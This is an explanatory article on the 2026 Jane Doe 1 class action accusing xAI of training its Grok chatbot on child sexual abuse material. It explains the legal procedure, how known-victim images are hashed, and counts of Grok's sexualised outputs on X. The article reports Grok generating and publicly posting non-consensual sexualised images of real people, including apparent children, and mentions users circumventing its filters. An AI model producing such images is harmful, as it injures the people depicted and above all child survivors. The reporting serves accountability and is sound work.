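# The Jane Doe 1 class action accusing xAI of training Grok on child sexual abuse material

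## What is the lawsuit, and what does a reader need to know first?

On 26 August 2026 a survivor of child sexual abuse, using the name Jane Doe 1, sued xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. She alleges that xAI trained Grok, its chatbot, which can also make and edit images and video, on child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Child-protection bodies use that term for images or videos showing the sexual abuse or sexual exploitation of a child. The term in US statutes is still "child pornography", so the older phrase appears in the court papers and in quotations from them.

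Jane Doe 1's two central allegations are that xAI used images of her childhood abuse as training data (the images and text from which a model learns) for Grok, and that Grok generated new child sexual abuse material (CSAM) depicting her. Both allegations were untested when she filed, and neither xAI nor its parent company SpaceX answered requests for comment, according to *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk's AI chatbot used photos of her*, a Guardian story carried by the Irish Examiner.

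### The parties and the case number

Two lawyers, Sarah London of Girard Sharp and Margaret Mabie of Marsh Law Firm, have spoken publicly for the plaintiff. Gizmodo's *Grok Not Only Generates Child Porn but Was Also Trained On It* quotes their press release, in which London accuses xAI of "knowingly training its models" on images of her client's abuse. Mabie says that xAI possessed, produced and distributed child sexual abuse material, each of which is a crime. These are advocates' statements, not court findings. The word "knowingly" matters because abuse images could be in a training set without anyone at the company knowing it.

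The plaintiff is seeking damages under federal law, mainly under Masha's Law, which lets victims of certain child-exploitation crimes sue. The Star's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images*, an AFP story, reports that she also wants the court to order xAI to destroy any illegal material it holds, and that she has demanded a jury trial.

"Jane Doe" is the usual American placeholder for a woman whom a court allows to withhold her name. Judges do not grant this automatically, and xAI recently lost a dispute over it in a separate suit about sexual deepfakes of adult women. On 30 July 2026, a California federal judge let the plaintiffs in that suit keep their pseudonyms because their fears of harm and retaliation were reasonable (Kim, 2026, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*).

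Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Doe v. xAI*, gives the case as *Doe 1 v. X.AI Corp. et al.*, No. 5:26-cv-09016, citing PacerMonitor, a commercial site that tracks federal dockets. But Hetzscholdt credits the commentary's text to ChatGPT, and language models sometimes invent legal citations, so anyone citing the number should first check it against the court's own docket. The number is plausible. Its leading 5 stands for the court's San Jose division, where Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images* (2026) places the filing. Its last five digits are also higher than those of two earlier suits against xAI in the same court, as they should be for a later filing.

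Those earlier suits are easy to confuse with this one. The March 2026 case also has a Jane Doe 1, who is a different person. Lieff Cabraser's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 16 March as No. 5:26-cv-02246, names three Jane Does, two of them minors. News reports usually call them the Tennessee teenagers. They allege that Grok turned non-explicit photographs of them into CSAM, whereas the August plaintiff says the source material was already CSAM, decades old and well known to the police. A January suit, which Law360's *DOE v. X.AI Corp. et al* (2026) lists as No. 5:26-cv-00772, is a third case with a nearly identical name.

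### What a complaint is, and who is suing

A complaint is the document that opens a civil suit. It sets out what the plaintiff says happened, which laws she thinks the defendant broke and what she wants the court to do. She does not have to prove anything at this stage. If the defendant asks for dismissal, the judge generally assumes the factual claims are true and decides whether they plausibly amount to a legal wrong. Evidence comes later, mostly through discovery, when each side can demand relevant documents and testimony from the other. Federal rules also let a plaintiff allege things she expects to find evidence for in discovery, provided she identifies them as such. This is important for the training allegation because xAI presumably has the best records of what went into Grok.

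The suit is a proposed class action, in which Jane Doe 1 is suing for herself and asking to represent a group of people with similar claims. According to Hetzscholdt's summary, the group would be people in the United States whose childhood images Grok altered into material that meets the legal definition of child pornography. The group becomes a class only if a judge approves it. Until then, its other members are not parties to the suit and have alleged nothing, and most of them probably do not know the suit exists.

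The lawsuit has a single plaintiff, Jane Doe 1, according to both the AFP and Guardian stories. CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos to train deepfake capabilities* wrongly describes a lawsuit "from thousands of real victims" and says that other anonymous individuals are plaintiffs alongside her. "Thousands" is an estimate of how large the class might be, and the Daily Journal correctly says that the proposed class "could consist of thousands". Thousands of people independently accusing xAI of training Grok on material depicting their abuse would carry more weight than one woman's complaint.

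### How child-protection bodies track known images

This case is unusual largely because the plaintiff's images were already in the catalogues. When American police seize a collection of CSAM, they commonly send copies to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit whose analysts compare the files with images of children whom investigators have already identified. US law also requires internet companies, including xAI, to report suspected child sexual exploitation to NCMEC, according to a Michigan Public (2026) story about the March suit.

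Pictures of one child often circulate together, and investigators call such a set a series. According to the AFP report, NCMEC first identified Jane Doe 1 as a victim in the early 2000s. Her lawyers say her series has circulated for about 20 years, and CyberScoop quotes their claim that police have submitted "hundreds of thousands of files" from it to NCMEC. That figure presumably counts copies from many seizures rather than distinct photographs.

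The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (the Canadian Centre) searches the internet for CSAM and asks whoever hosts it to take it down. The plaintiff's lawyers say the Canadian Centre found AI-generated CSAM depicting her on X, the social network into which xAI has built Grok. If that is right, an expert third party's finding would support the generation allegation, but for now this is the lawyers' account.

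Both organisations rely on hashes. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file, and it lets people recognise copies of a known image without looking at it. Cryptographic hashes catch only exact copies, because changing a single pixel produces a completely different code. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes. In one simple version, the software shrinks a picture to an 8-by-8 grid of grey squares, then writes 1 for every square brighter than the average and 0 for every darker one, giving a string of 64 digits. Resizing or recompressing the picture changes few or none of the digits. If two strings differ in two or three places, the pictures are very likely copies of each other, while strings from unrelated pictures typically differ in around 32.

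This makes one claim in the coverage hard to interpret. CyberScoop reports an allegation that the plaintiff's material has "well known hash-values" which have turned up in deepfakes made with Grok, and the Guardian likewise reports that the Canadian Centre used the images' fingerprints to identify the AI-generated ones. But a wholly new picture would not normally share a hash with an old one, even if it showed the same person. A match is more likely if someone altered a catalogued image and left most of it intact. Or the hashes may only have led analysts to the right series, and they then recognised the victim by eye. Neither story specifies which happened, and the answer matters for both allegations. An altered copy of a known image would suggest that somebody gave Grok the original to work on, which is different from Grok having learned her appearance in training.

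Cataloguing also helps the plaintiff show that the child in the AI-generated abuse imagery is real, which is often difficult. Mabie told the Guardian that in many criminal cases nobody can prove this. Here, she said, the link to a known series ties the new material to an identifiable, living person.

The FBI's Child Exploitation Notification Program is one way survivors learn that their images are still circulating. It can notify identified victims when investigators find their images in a case, if they have chosen to receive notices. The complaint describes Jane Doe 1 as a victim whom the programme tracks, and CyberScoop reports that she still gets these updates. The notices are good evidence that her images remain in circulation and that a company gathering pictures from the internet in bulk could have collected them, but they don't show that xAI did.

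### How an image model learns

An image model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that start out random. To train it, developers collect an enormous number of images, usually with captions. In one common method, software adds random noise to an image and has the model estimate that noise, using the caption as a guide. The software measures the error and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After many repetitions, the model can start from pure noise and remove a little at a time to produce a new picture that fits a written request.

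The finished model stores what it retains from its training pictures across its parameters, not as image files. Most of this is general patterns, such as how light falls on a face, but a model can sometimes reproduce a particular training image closely, which researchers call memorisation. Deleting a picture's file after training does not remove its influence from the parameters.

Many image tools can also alter a photograph that a user uploads, without any change to the model's parameters. Grok could therefore have generated new images of the plaintiff from an uploaded file even if xAI had never trained it on her pictures. Her pictures could also have been in the training data without Grok ever producing a recognisable image of her, so either of her two allegations could be true without the other. The Guardian quotes the complaint as saying that Grok generated the material "using real images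 of Plaintiff and class members", which would fit either training on those images or altering uploaded ones.

The training allegation has two versions, which news reports tend to conflate. The first is that a dataset xAI used contained the old, catalogued images of Jane Doe 1. The second is that xAI used Grok's output as further training material. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* leads with this second claim, that xAI "recycles those outputs". The first claim would need evidence of what was in xAI's datasets, while the second would need evidence of what the company did with Grok's output after people had started using it.

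### Grok, X, xAI and SpaceX

The defendant has changed owners and names, so sources refer to it differently. Musk bought the social network Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X. He founded xAI, which develops Grok, in 2023, and xAI bought X in March 2025. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. In July 2026 xAI took the name SpaceXAI, as Michigan Public reported, but most coverage of the August lawsuit still uses the name xAI. Court papers use the formal names of the legal entities, so the March complaint is against X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC.

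Grok's connection to X matters more to the lawsuit than the corporate history. KQED reports that from December 2024, paying subscribers could tag Grok in a post on X and ask it to edit an image, and Grok would then post the result publicly as a reply. This meant a single request could both create an image and publish it.

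## How did Grok come to make sexual images of real people on X?

Only paying subscribers could use Grok's image editing on X for its first year, which began in December 2024. KQED reports that four people suing xAI in San Jose over Grok deepfakes say users quickly began sending instructions like "Remove her clothes". By May 2025, cases had surfaced of Grok replacing women's clothes with bikinis or lingerie.

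### "Spicy mode"

In August 2025 xAI launched Grok Imagine, a tool for making pictures and short videos, with a "spicy" setting for sexual content. Virginia and Oregon sued the company in November 2026. They say the setting lets users turn a photograph of a person into a nude or sexual image or video, according to *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok* (Reuters, in Claims Journal, 2026).

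Virginia alleges that Grok was behind its rivals, so xAI promoted spicy mode and dropped the industry's usual safeguards to win tens of millions of new users. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the state also cites xAI's early marketing of Grok as a chatbot for "spicy questions" that most others reject. That marketing concerned text answers, so it is weak evidence that xAI planned for sexual pictures. The name of the image setting, spicy mode, is better evidence because it openly advertised sexual output.

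Still, making sexual pictures of invented adults is different from undressing real people, which xAI's rules forbid. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) quotes a July 2026 court filing in which xAI lists "undressing or nudifying real persons" among the things users may not do. The dispute is mostly about whether xAI built Grok to enforce that rule.

### The surge of December and January

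In December 2025 xAI opened the image tools, which had required a subscription, to all X users. Late that month Musk announced a feature for editing images on X with one click. Users did not need the consent of the person in the photograph at any point.

One of the San Jose plaintiffs, a South Carolina woman, says she posted a fully clothed photo of herself on 2 January and found the next day that Grok had publicly posted a new image made from it. Another, from Ohio, posted a photo on 1 January and says Grok published at least six altered versions over the next two days. These are allegations in court filings, but they match what reporters and researchers saw on X that week.

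Musk joined in on 31 December. Someone had already used Grok to put a bikini on the actor Ben Affleck in a well-known picture of him smoking. Musk asked for his own head in place of Affleck's and, according to Techdirt, replied "perfect" to the result. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Musk also shared a picture of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top.

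Conger and colleagues counted Grok's image posts using data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. They found more than 4.4 million between 31 December and 8 January, about fourteen times the 311,762 in the previous nine days.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to Musk's bikini picture. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) dates the surge to 29 December, two days before the picture and shortly after he announced one-click editing. The Center, a British nonprofit that studies online hate and disinformation, used a total of about 4.6 million images for 29 December to 8 January. If that total is comparable with the Times's, around 200,000 of the images date from 29 and 30 December, which would be most of the 311,762 that the Times counted before Musk's posts. So use was probably already rising steeply,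 and the new button is the most likely reason. Musk's posts may well have multiplied it, but New Year's Eve and heavy press coverage came at the same time.

X benefited from the traffic. Nikita Bier, its head of product, posted on 6 January that the site had just had the highest engagement in its history, though he did not mention the images.

### The company's first responses

The admission that news outlets quoted most in those days came from the chatbot. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a post from Grok's account saying that "we" were urgently fixing "lapses in safeguards". Grok generates that account's replies to users, so the post is poor evidence of what anyone at xAI had found. But Parsa Tajik, a member of xAI's technical staff, wrote from his own account that the team was looking into tightening its guardrails.

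X's first official response came on Saturday 3 January. X's safety team blamed users for prompting Grok to produce CSAM and warned them of suspensions and legal consequences, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). X did not apologize for how Grok worked. Musk also said that people who used Grok this way would "suffer consequences".

On 8 January xAI limited Grok's image creation on X to paying users (the Center gives the date as 9 January). Conger and colleagues found that this significantly reduced the number of images. Virginia objects that it did not stop people from making them and "simply made that generation profitable". Both can be true, because the people who could still make such images were now paying xAI. The company could presumably also identify them more easily.

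### How many images, and how many of children?

Outsiders could count Grok's replies on X because they were public. The Center randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.62 million images Grok produced on X over the 11 days to 8 January. It classed 12,995 of the 20,000 as sexualised, and 101 as sexualised images that appeared to show children.

The sample contained about one image in every 231, so its 101 sexualised images of children represent roughly 23,300 on X. The Center's own figure, from unrounded numbers, is 23,338. Scaled the same way, the sample's 12,995 sexualised images of people of all ages represent 3.0 million, or about 190 a minute. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives the children's figure as one image every 41 seconds, which is the same estimate spread evenly over 11 days.

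The figure for children rests on only 101 images, and another random sample of 20,000 could easily have contained 85 or 115 by chance. The reported 95% interval is 17,099 to 30,039. The textbook formula for a sample of this size gives a narrower range, about 19,000 to 28,000, so the reported interval presumably allows for some error besides chance.

The larger question is what the researchers counted. They treated an image as sexualised if it was photorealistic and met any one of these conditions:

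- it showed a person in a sexual position, angle or situation;
- it showed a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing;
- it depicted sexual fluids.

The second condition is broad enough to include an ordinary-looking picture of a woman in a swimsuit on a beach and, as worded, one of a child in a swimsuit. US criminal law is much narrower, so 23,338 is not a count of illegal images. The researchers also took steps to avoid viewing CSAM, so the study was not designed to measure how much of it Grok produced.

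Software did most of the sorting. The Center reports an F1 score of 95% for the tool that picked out sexualised images. F1 combines the share of flagged images that really were sexualised with the share of sexualised images that the tool flagged. Errors of that size barely change the total for a category that makes up 65% of the sample, but they would make the count for a category of 0.5% unreliable. If software wrongly labelled 1% of the 20,000 images as showing sexualised children, that would add 200 false cases to about 100 real ones.

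After an AI-assisted first pass, people at the Center reviewed the images to confirm that the person shown was clearly under 18. This review removes false alarms, but reviewers who see only the images the software flagged can't find children it missed. Requiring that the person be clearly under 18 also leaves out many older teenagers. The estimate is therefore, if anything, too low by the Center's own definition.

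The Center did not have the prompts or the original pictures, so it could not tell which images were edits of real photographs and which Grok had made from a written description alone, whether the people shown had consented, or whether an original was already sexualised. Some of the 3.0 million images presumably show people who do not exist, or users who asked for pictures of themselves. The study also covers only images on X, so it leaves out anything people made privately in Grok's app or on its website. The Center does not report comparing the images with catalogues of known victims, so its count does not show whether Grok made images of Jane Doe 1.

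Two other groups counted Grok's sexual images at about the same time. AI Forensics, a Paris-based nonprofit, published *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) on 5 January. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images containing women and another to identify which were sexual, then checked a selection by hand.

| Who counted | Period | Images analysed | Sexual content | Children |
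| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | Over 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal attire | 2% showed someone who looked 18 or younger |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | At least 41% were sexualised images of women | No separate figure |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | 65% were sexualised images of anyone | 0.5% were sexualised images of apparent children |

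The estimates differ about as much as their definitions would suggest. The Times counted only women and estimated 1.8 million images, which it called conservative, while the Center counted men, women and children and estimated 3.0 million. AI Forensics' figure for children, 2%, is much higher than the Center's 0.5%, but it includes people who looked exactly 18, does not require the image to be sexualised, and relies on Google's Gemini model to judge age.

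The Center is an advocacy group that Musk sued in 2023 over how it had collected data from X for research on hate speech. A court dismissed the case, and his appeal was pending in January 2026. The group's advocacy and its dispute with Musk are reasons to look closely at its methods. But the Times also found millions of sexualised images using its own data and classifier, so the overall scale seems solid. The estimate for children has not been checked as closely.

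### Musk's "literally zero"

On 14 January, six days after the Center's study period ended, Musk wrote that he was "not aware of any naked underage images" from Grok, adding "Literally zero". CyberScoop reports that he also claimed Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal, and implied that users were mainly responsible for the images they made with it.

Musk's denial and the figure of 23,338 in the Center's study, published eight days later, could both be accurate. Musk was talking about nakedness and what he knew, while the Center could count an image because a child was in swimwear or underwear.

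A finding by the Internet Watch Foundation, the British body that classifies and flags online CSAM, is harder to reconcile with what Musk wrote. On 8 January, Bloomberg's *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk's Grok, Watchdog Says* (2026) reported that the foundation had found "sexualized and topless" images of girls aged 11 to 13 on the dark web. The foundation judged these images clearly illegal, but had found no Grok images on X that it judged the same way. The report says only that Grok allegedly made the dark web images. Musk may have doubted that, or not have seen the report, but it was public six days before he wrote "zero".

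xAI no longer maintains that Grok has made no CSAM. In July it sued a user, alleging that he had created CSAM with Grok. In that filing xAI also said that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to NCMEC, leading to at least 244 arrests. These totals don't show how many images Grok made, because the filing, as Techdirt quotes it, does not separate Grok's output from abuse images that users uploaded, or successful requests from ones that Grok blocked.

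### What xAI changed, and whether it worked

Later on 14 January, X's safety team announced new limits. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* and Molla, in *X says it’s stopping Grok from putting real people in bikinis*, describe three measures:

1. Grok's account on X would stop altering images of real people to put them in revealing clothing. This applied to paying and non-paying users everywhere.
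2. xAI would stop people from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and the like in places where such images are illegal.
3. Only paying subscribers could create or edit images through Grok on X at all.

All of this concerned Grok on X. Matthews (2026) noted in the Washington Times that the safety team did not mention the standalone Grok website.

Reporters tested the new limits immediately. Molla, who did not pay for X, could still edit an image while writing her story. Matthews reports that staff at The Verge could still undress people in pictures and put Musk in a bikini the next day. These tests show that the limits did not block every request, but a rollout can take a day or two, and a few successful attempts are weak evidence of how often a request would succeed.

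AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) is more useful because it repeats a measurement. In the group's first sample, about half of Grok's images on X showed people in minimal attire. By 13 and 14 January the share was below 10%. Most of the fall happened before the 14 January announcement, so it was probably caused by the restriction of 8 January or by changes xAI had not publicised.

AI Forensics found that Grok would produce far more explicit material on its app and website than on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. On 19 January, AI Forensics was still finding images from Grok Imagine of people it suspected were minors. Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January that Grok had mostly stopped producing bikini pictures of women on request on X, though it would still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, while the app and website continued to generate sexual content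 in private.

Later tests found the problem persisting:

- In February, Reuters found that Grok still generated sexualised images of people even when the user stated that the subject had not consented, according to Claims Journal.
- In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit AI-generated material still on Grok's platform. Hutchinson (2026), in *X’s Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images*, reported research showing that users could still make new deepfake nudes.
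- In September, the New York Times reported a finding by the Canadian Centre that Grok had enabled users to generate CSAM. Hutchinson (2026), in *X continues to host CSAM content*, adds that the newspaper's own experiment found users still sharing CSAM on X, including material that authorities had already flagged. That second result concerns X's screening of uploads rather than Grok's image generator, but it bears on the claim that posts on X carried abuse images into Grok's training data.

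xAI gave its fullest public account on 23 November 2026, the day Virginia and Oregon sued. By then it had renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, quotes a spokesperson as calling the protection of children "non-negotiable". People who tried to make this material with Grok Imagine, the company said, had deliberately broken its terms and were "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It said that when some of them succeeded earlier in the year it "acted promptly" to tighten the protections, and that it keeps testing and adjusting them as abusers change tactics.

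"Promptly" is generous, because the 14 January limits came two weeks after the surge began and did not apply to the app or website. Whether the claim about circumvention holds depends on which images the company means. In early January, people could get bikini pictures of strangers just by asking in plain words under public posts, and Grok published the results. But the November statement is about sexual images of minors and explicit images of real people, and some users probably did have to work around a filter to get those. Virginia itself alleges that users openly traded prompts for getting past Grok's limits and that the company was slow to respond.

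Virginia also claims that X's January statements about its fixes were "false, deceptive or misleading", partly because people could still make the same images through the app and website. The company's best reply may be that its 14 January announcement covered only Grok on X. An ordinary reader might not have noticed that limit, and no court has yet ruled on the question.

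## What does the suit say Grok did with Jane Doe 1's photographs?

Jane Doe 1's complaint, in its central sentence on the matter as quoted by CyberScoop, accuses xAI of using Grok to make images of her and of the catalogued series that shows her abuse. The complaint covers this only briefly, but it is the main public source on whether Grok ever made a picture of her. The researchers who counted Grok's images on X measured how many there were, so their figures can't show whether Grok made any of her.

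According to the complaint, a man began abusing Jane Doe 1 when she was of pre-school age and continued for years to make material for distribution online. She alleges that Grok used this material to produce new abuse images of her. Most other plaintiffs suing over Grok say it started from innocent pictures. In July, Lieff Cabraser, a law firm acting for the Tennessee teenagers, added to their suit two plaintiffs whose family photographs someone allegedly turned into CSAM with the Grok app. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, alleges that Grok altered real photos of her, including some from her childhood, to show her naked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026).

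Some of the other cases also involve a known suspect. CyberScoop describes a claim that a man used Grok to make thousands of abuse images of his stepdaughter. xAI itself has sued a South Carolina man whom it accuses of generating CSAM with Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible for what*). News reports of Jane Doe 1's complaint don't identify the user who asked for her images, and they don't give the number of images or the date Grok made them.

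These gaps are less damaging than they may sound, because possessing CSAM is a crime. Jane Doe 1 can't go looking for the images, and her lawyers can't simply attach examples to a court filing. xAI presumably has records of what people asked Grok to make, but until discovery, the claim that such images exist rests largely on the Canadian Centre's findings.

### What the Canadian Centre found, and where

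The suit says the Canadian Centre identified AI-generated material depicting the plaintiff, according to the AFP story in The Star. Neither that story nor the Guardian's quotes the Centre.

The news reports don't explain how the Canadian Centre or the plaintiff's lawyers tied the AI-generated images of Jane Doe 1 to Grok. The source would be obvious if Grok's own account had posted the images on X in reply to a user, but an ordinary user could have posted images made with another generator that can produce abuse imagery. The New York Times reported in September that the Canadian Centre had found that Grok had enabled users to generate CSAM. That makes the link more plausible, though the finding, as reported, was about Grok in general.

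Accounts also differ on where the material appeared. CyberScoop quotes the complaint: "CSAM depicting Plaintiff has been found on xAI" in the course of investigative reporting, takedown requests and criminal cases. Because xAI is a company, "on xAI" could mean on X, on the Grok app and website, or on the company's own servers. It is also unclear from the quotation whether the material was AI-generated, since the statement would be true even if users had only posted copies of the old photographs on X.

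The plaintiff's lawyers told the Guardian that the Canadian Centre had identified AI-generated images of her on X, according to the Guardian's story in the Irish Examiner. CyberScoop's paraphrase of the complaint also describes deepfakes that were made with Grok, linked to her hashes, and spread on X. AFP mentions publication on X only as part of the allegation that xAI built Grok to alter photographs of identifiable people and then published the results there.

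The complaint alleges that Grok's design put sexual images of real people on X, and it seems to allege that AI-generated images of Jane Doe 1 ended up there too. The passages journalists have quoted don't show whether it alleges that Grok's account posted any of hers. If Grok's account did, xAI's system both made and published the image, whereas a user who made it privately in the app and later uploaded it to X would be the publisher.

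Much of the rest of the complaint is about Grok's users in general, including its claims about weak filters and "spicy mode" and its use of the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimates. These claims make it easier to believe that Grok would have produced an image of Jane Doe 1 if asked, but they don't show that anyone asked. The Center's estimate of 23,338 images of apparent children is particularly weak support, because its definition included children in swimwear. The material alleged here is far more serious, and a filter that allowed swimwear images might still have blocked it.

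### Altering a photograph or drawing on training

One of the two ways an image tool can produce a picture of a particular person is to alter a photograph that a user supplies. The software converts the photograph into numbers, which guide the model along with the written request, so the new picture keeps much of the old one, such as the face, the pose or the room. A woman alleges that Grok did this to a photo she had posted of herself clothed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*.

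The other way is for the model to draw on what it learned in training, without being given a photograph. This works well for celebrities, because the internet holds thousands of captioned pictures of them. For a private person, the model would normally need to have been trained on many pictures of her, or on the same few many times, and to have connected them with something a user might ask for. That is conceivable in Jane Doe 1's case, given how widely her series has circulated. But it could have happened only if xAI trained Grok on her images, which is the suit's other allegation and needs separate evidence.

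The complaint, as reported, fits the first route better. AFP's account is about altering real photographs, and if Hetzscholdt's machine-written summary is right, the proposed class definition also mentions alteration.

The Guardian's account of the sequence supports the same reading. The newspaper reports that the lawyers accuse xAI of adding CSAM depicting their client to its datasets after the new images had been posted publicly. If so, Grok made those images before that training, so the training can't explain them. Gizmodo describes the reverse order, in which xAI trained Grok on the plaintiff's abuse images and Grok made new ones as a result. The complaint may allege both. But her lawyers would be wise to keep the generation claim separate from the training claim, because alteration is much easier to prove than training.

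If Grok altered a photograph, someone must have supplied it. That person probably committed a serious crime, and xAI will probably blame them. But the photograph would have been one that child-protection bodies had catalogued years earlier, or a version of one, and xAI could have checked it against those bodies' hash lists before Grok processed it. The evidence would be in xAI's records of uploads, requests and outputs, if the company kept them.

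If Grok instead drew on its training, no user would have needed the original, and the people who chose the training data would bear more of the responsibility. The evidence would be in xAI's datasets. The remedy would also differ, because xAI could quickly block uploads of known images, but that would not remove what the model had already learned.

### Recognising a known victim in a new image

A cryptographic hash can't match a picture to its original once Grok has altered it, but a perceptual hash may still work. If an edit redraws a quarter of the picture in the simple 8-by-8 version, 16 of the 64 squares are affected. About half of those will keep the same digit by chance, so roughly 8 digits change. That is more than the two or three that typically change in an ordinary copy, but far fewer than the 32 or so expected between unrelated pictures. If each digit were a coin toss, fewer than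 one in a billion comparisons of unrelated pictures would show 8 or fewer differences.

False matches are much more common than that figure implies, because many real pictures share a layout, with a bright subject in the middle and darker edges. Software that accepts looser matches will flag more innocent pictures, so analysts treat a loose match as a reason to look at the picture. The plaintiff's lawyers may have meant a loose match when they said that the Canadian Centre used the images' fingerprints to identify the AI-generated ones.

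Someone who knows the series can then compare the details that the edit did not change, such as furniture, bedding, a pattern on a wall, a birthmark or the exact position of an arm. Investigators link ordinary photographs in the same way. If several details match one catalogued photograph, the new image almost certainly derives from it, and the identification is about as firm as the original one.

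If Grok made the whole scene from scratch, analysts may have only the face to identify a victim by. Face-recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers and measures how close two lists are. A match becomes much less reliable as the software searches more people. Suppose it wrongly matches two different children once in 100,000 comparisons and the catalogue holds 20,000 children. Nearly one new image in five would then match at least one wrong child. If a hash or a user's request had already suggested a single victim, the software would make only one comparison, with a 1 in 100,000 risk of a false match.

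These figures are invented, and real error rates are probably higher for young children than for most adults. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested face-recognition programs in 2019, it found more false matches among children and the elderly than among other adults. Generated faces add another problem because a model can produce a face that accidentally resembles a real child or blends several children.

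Mabie told the Guardian that "we know that it is an identifiable victim." That is fair if the images are altered versions of catalogued photographs, but "know" is too strong if they only show a similar face. A court would want to hear from the Canadian Centre's analysts which details they compared, and whether a second person reached the same conclusion without knowing the first one's answer.

### AI imagery of other known victims

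Offenders were making AI images of known victims before Grok could edit photographs on X. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation studied a dark web forum where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in one month. Its analysts assessed the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged 2,978 of them illegal under British law. The images included some of known victims. In a 2024 report the foundation described a web page that linked to AI models offenders had adapted to produce images of 128 named victims.

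This evidence helps both sides. It shows that some offenders specifically want new pictures of children whose abuse images already circulate, so someone has very likely tried to get them from Grok. But the foundation was mostly describing openly available models that people can run on their own computers. An AI-generated image of Jane Doe 1 could have come from one of those models, and xAI's lawyers will presumably ask how anyone ruled that out.

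The Internet Watch Foundation found 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, and placed about two thirds of them in the most severe category under British law. Video generators improved a great deal in 2025, which probably explains most of the rise. These counts are less informative about known victims than earlier figures, because they include every AI video the foundation confirmed, whether or not anyone had recognised the child.

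NCMEC received about 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Amazon had sent the vast majority of the 2025 reports, after finding suspected abuse material in data it had gathered to train AI. Most of the 2025 reports therefore concern material in training data rather than images that AI had made.

None of these totals is the number of known victims who appear in AI imagery. To count them, analysts would have to compare each new image with the catalogues by the methods above, and they would miss many victims whose face or setting a generator had changed. The 128 names are a minimum, taken from a single web page.

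### What continued circulation does to survivors

The Canadian Centre surveyed 150 survivors of recorded child sexual abuse for a 2017 report. About two thirds said the distribution of the images affected them differently from the abuse itself, often because the distribution never ends. Nearly 70% worried about being recognised by someone who had seen the images, and 30 respondents said they had been.

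Gewirtz-Meydan and colleagues reported similar findings in *The complex experience of child pornography survivors* (2018), a survey of 133 adults. Nearly half worried all the time that people who saw the images would recognise them, and about as many constantly worried that viewers would think they had taken part willingly.

Neither survey used a random sample. Survivors who are in touch with support organisations and willing to answer questions about the images may be more distressed than others, or may be coping better. Many victims also don't know their images are online. The percentages could therefore be well off for survivors as a whole. But the same fears appeared in two separate surveys, and they are reasonable for people whose pictures strangers still trade.

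Both surveys predate today's image generators, so they can't show how much harm an AI-generated image adds for someone whose real images have circulated for 20 years. xAI could argue that it adds little. But Jane Doe 1 argues in her complaint, as quoted by Gizmodo, that survivors' likeness can be "reproduced, transformed, and redistributed at scale", which repeatedly takes away their control over the imagery. The Tennessee teenagers argue in their own complaint, according to Law360's *Grok Makes Child Abuse Images For XAI's Profit, Victims Say*, that a generated video looks entirely real to a viewer and that the child's identifying features will "forever be attached" to it.

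There are practical reasons to think the added harm is real. A new image can show abuse that never happened, and a viewer who recognises the survivor can't know that. It can also undo some of the work of cataloguing, because a sufficiently different picture of the same child has an unlisted hash. Websites can't automatically block copies of it until someone finds it, recognises her and adds it to the list.

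## Why does the suit say Grok was trained on images of her abuse?

Jane Doe 1 alleges that abuse images got into Grok's training data in three ways:

- A dataset that xAI used contained files matching the known hashes of her abuse images.
- Users posted CSAM on X, and xAI trained on it because the companies' terms allow training on public posts.
- xAI fed abuse images that Grok had made back into its training.

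The claim about hashes is the most specific and would be the most damaging to xAI, but the press has reported almost no basis for it. Reporters have explained the claims about X posts and Grok's own output more fully, and both depend heavily on the wording of terms of service.

### Her known images and an unnamed dataset

Tech Times UK's *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images* (2026) and the Daily Journal report this allegation, but neither names a dataset or explains how the plaintiff's lawyers know what Grok was trained on.

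The detail about hashes comes from Hetzscholdt's machine-written summary, which says the complaint alleges that her "long-established hashed imagery" was part of a dataset xAI used. CyberScoop, which quotes the complaint directly, instead connects her hashes with deepfakes that people made with Grok. That would be evidence about Grok's output rather than its training data.

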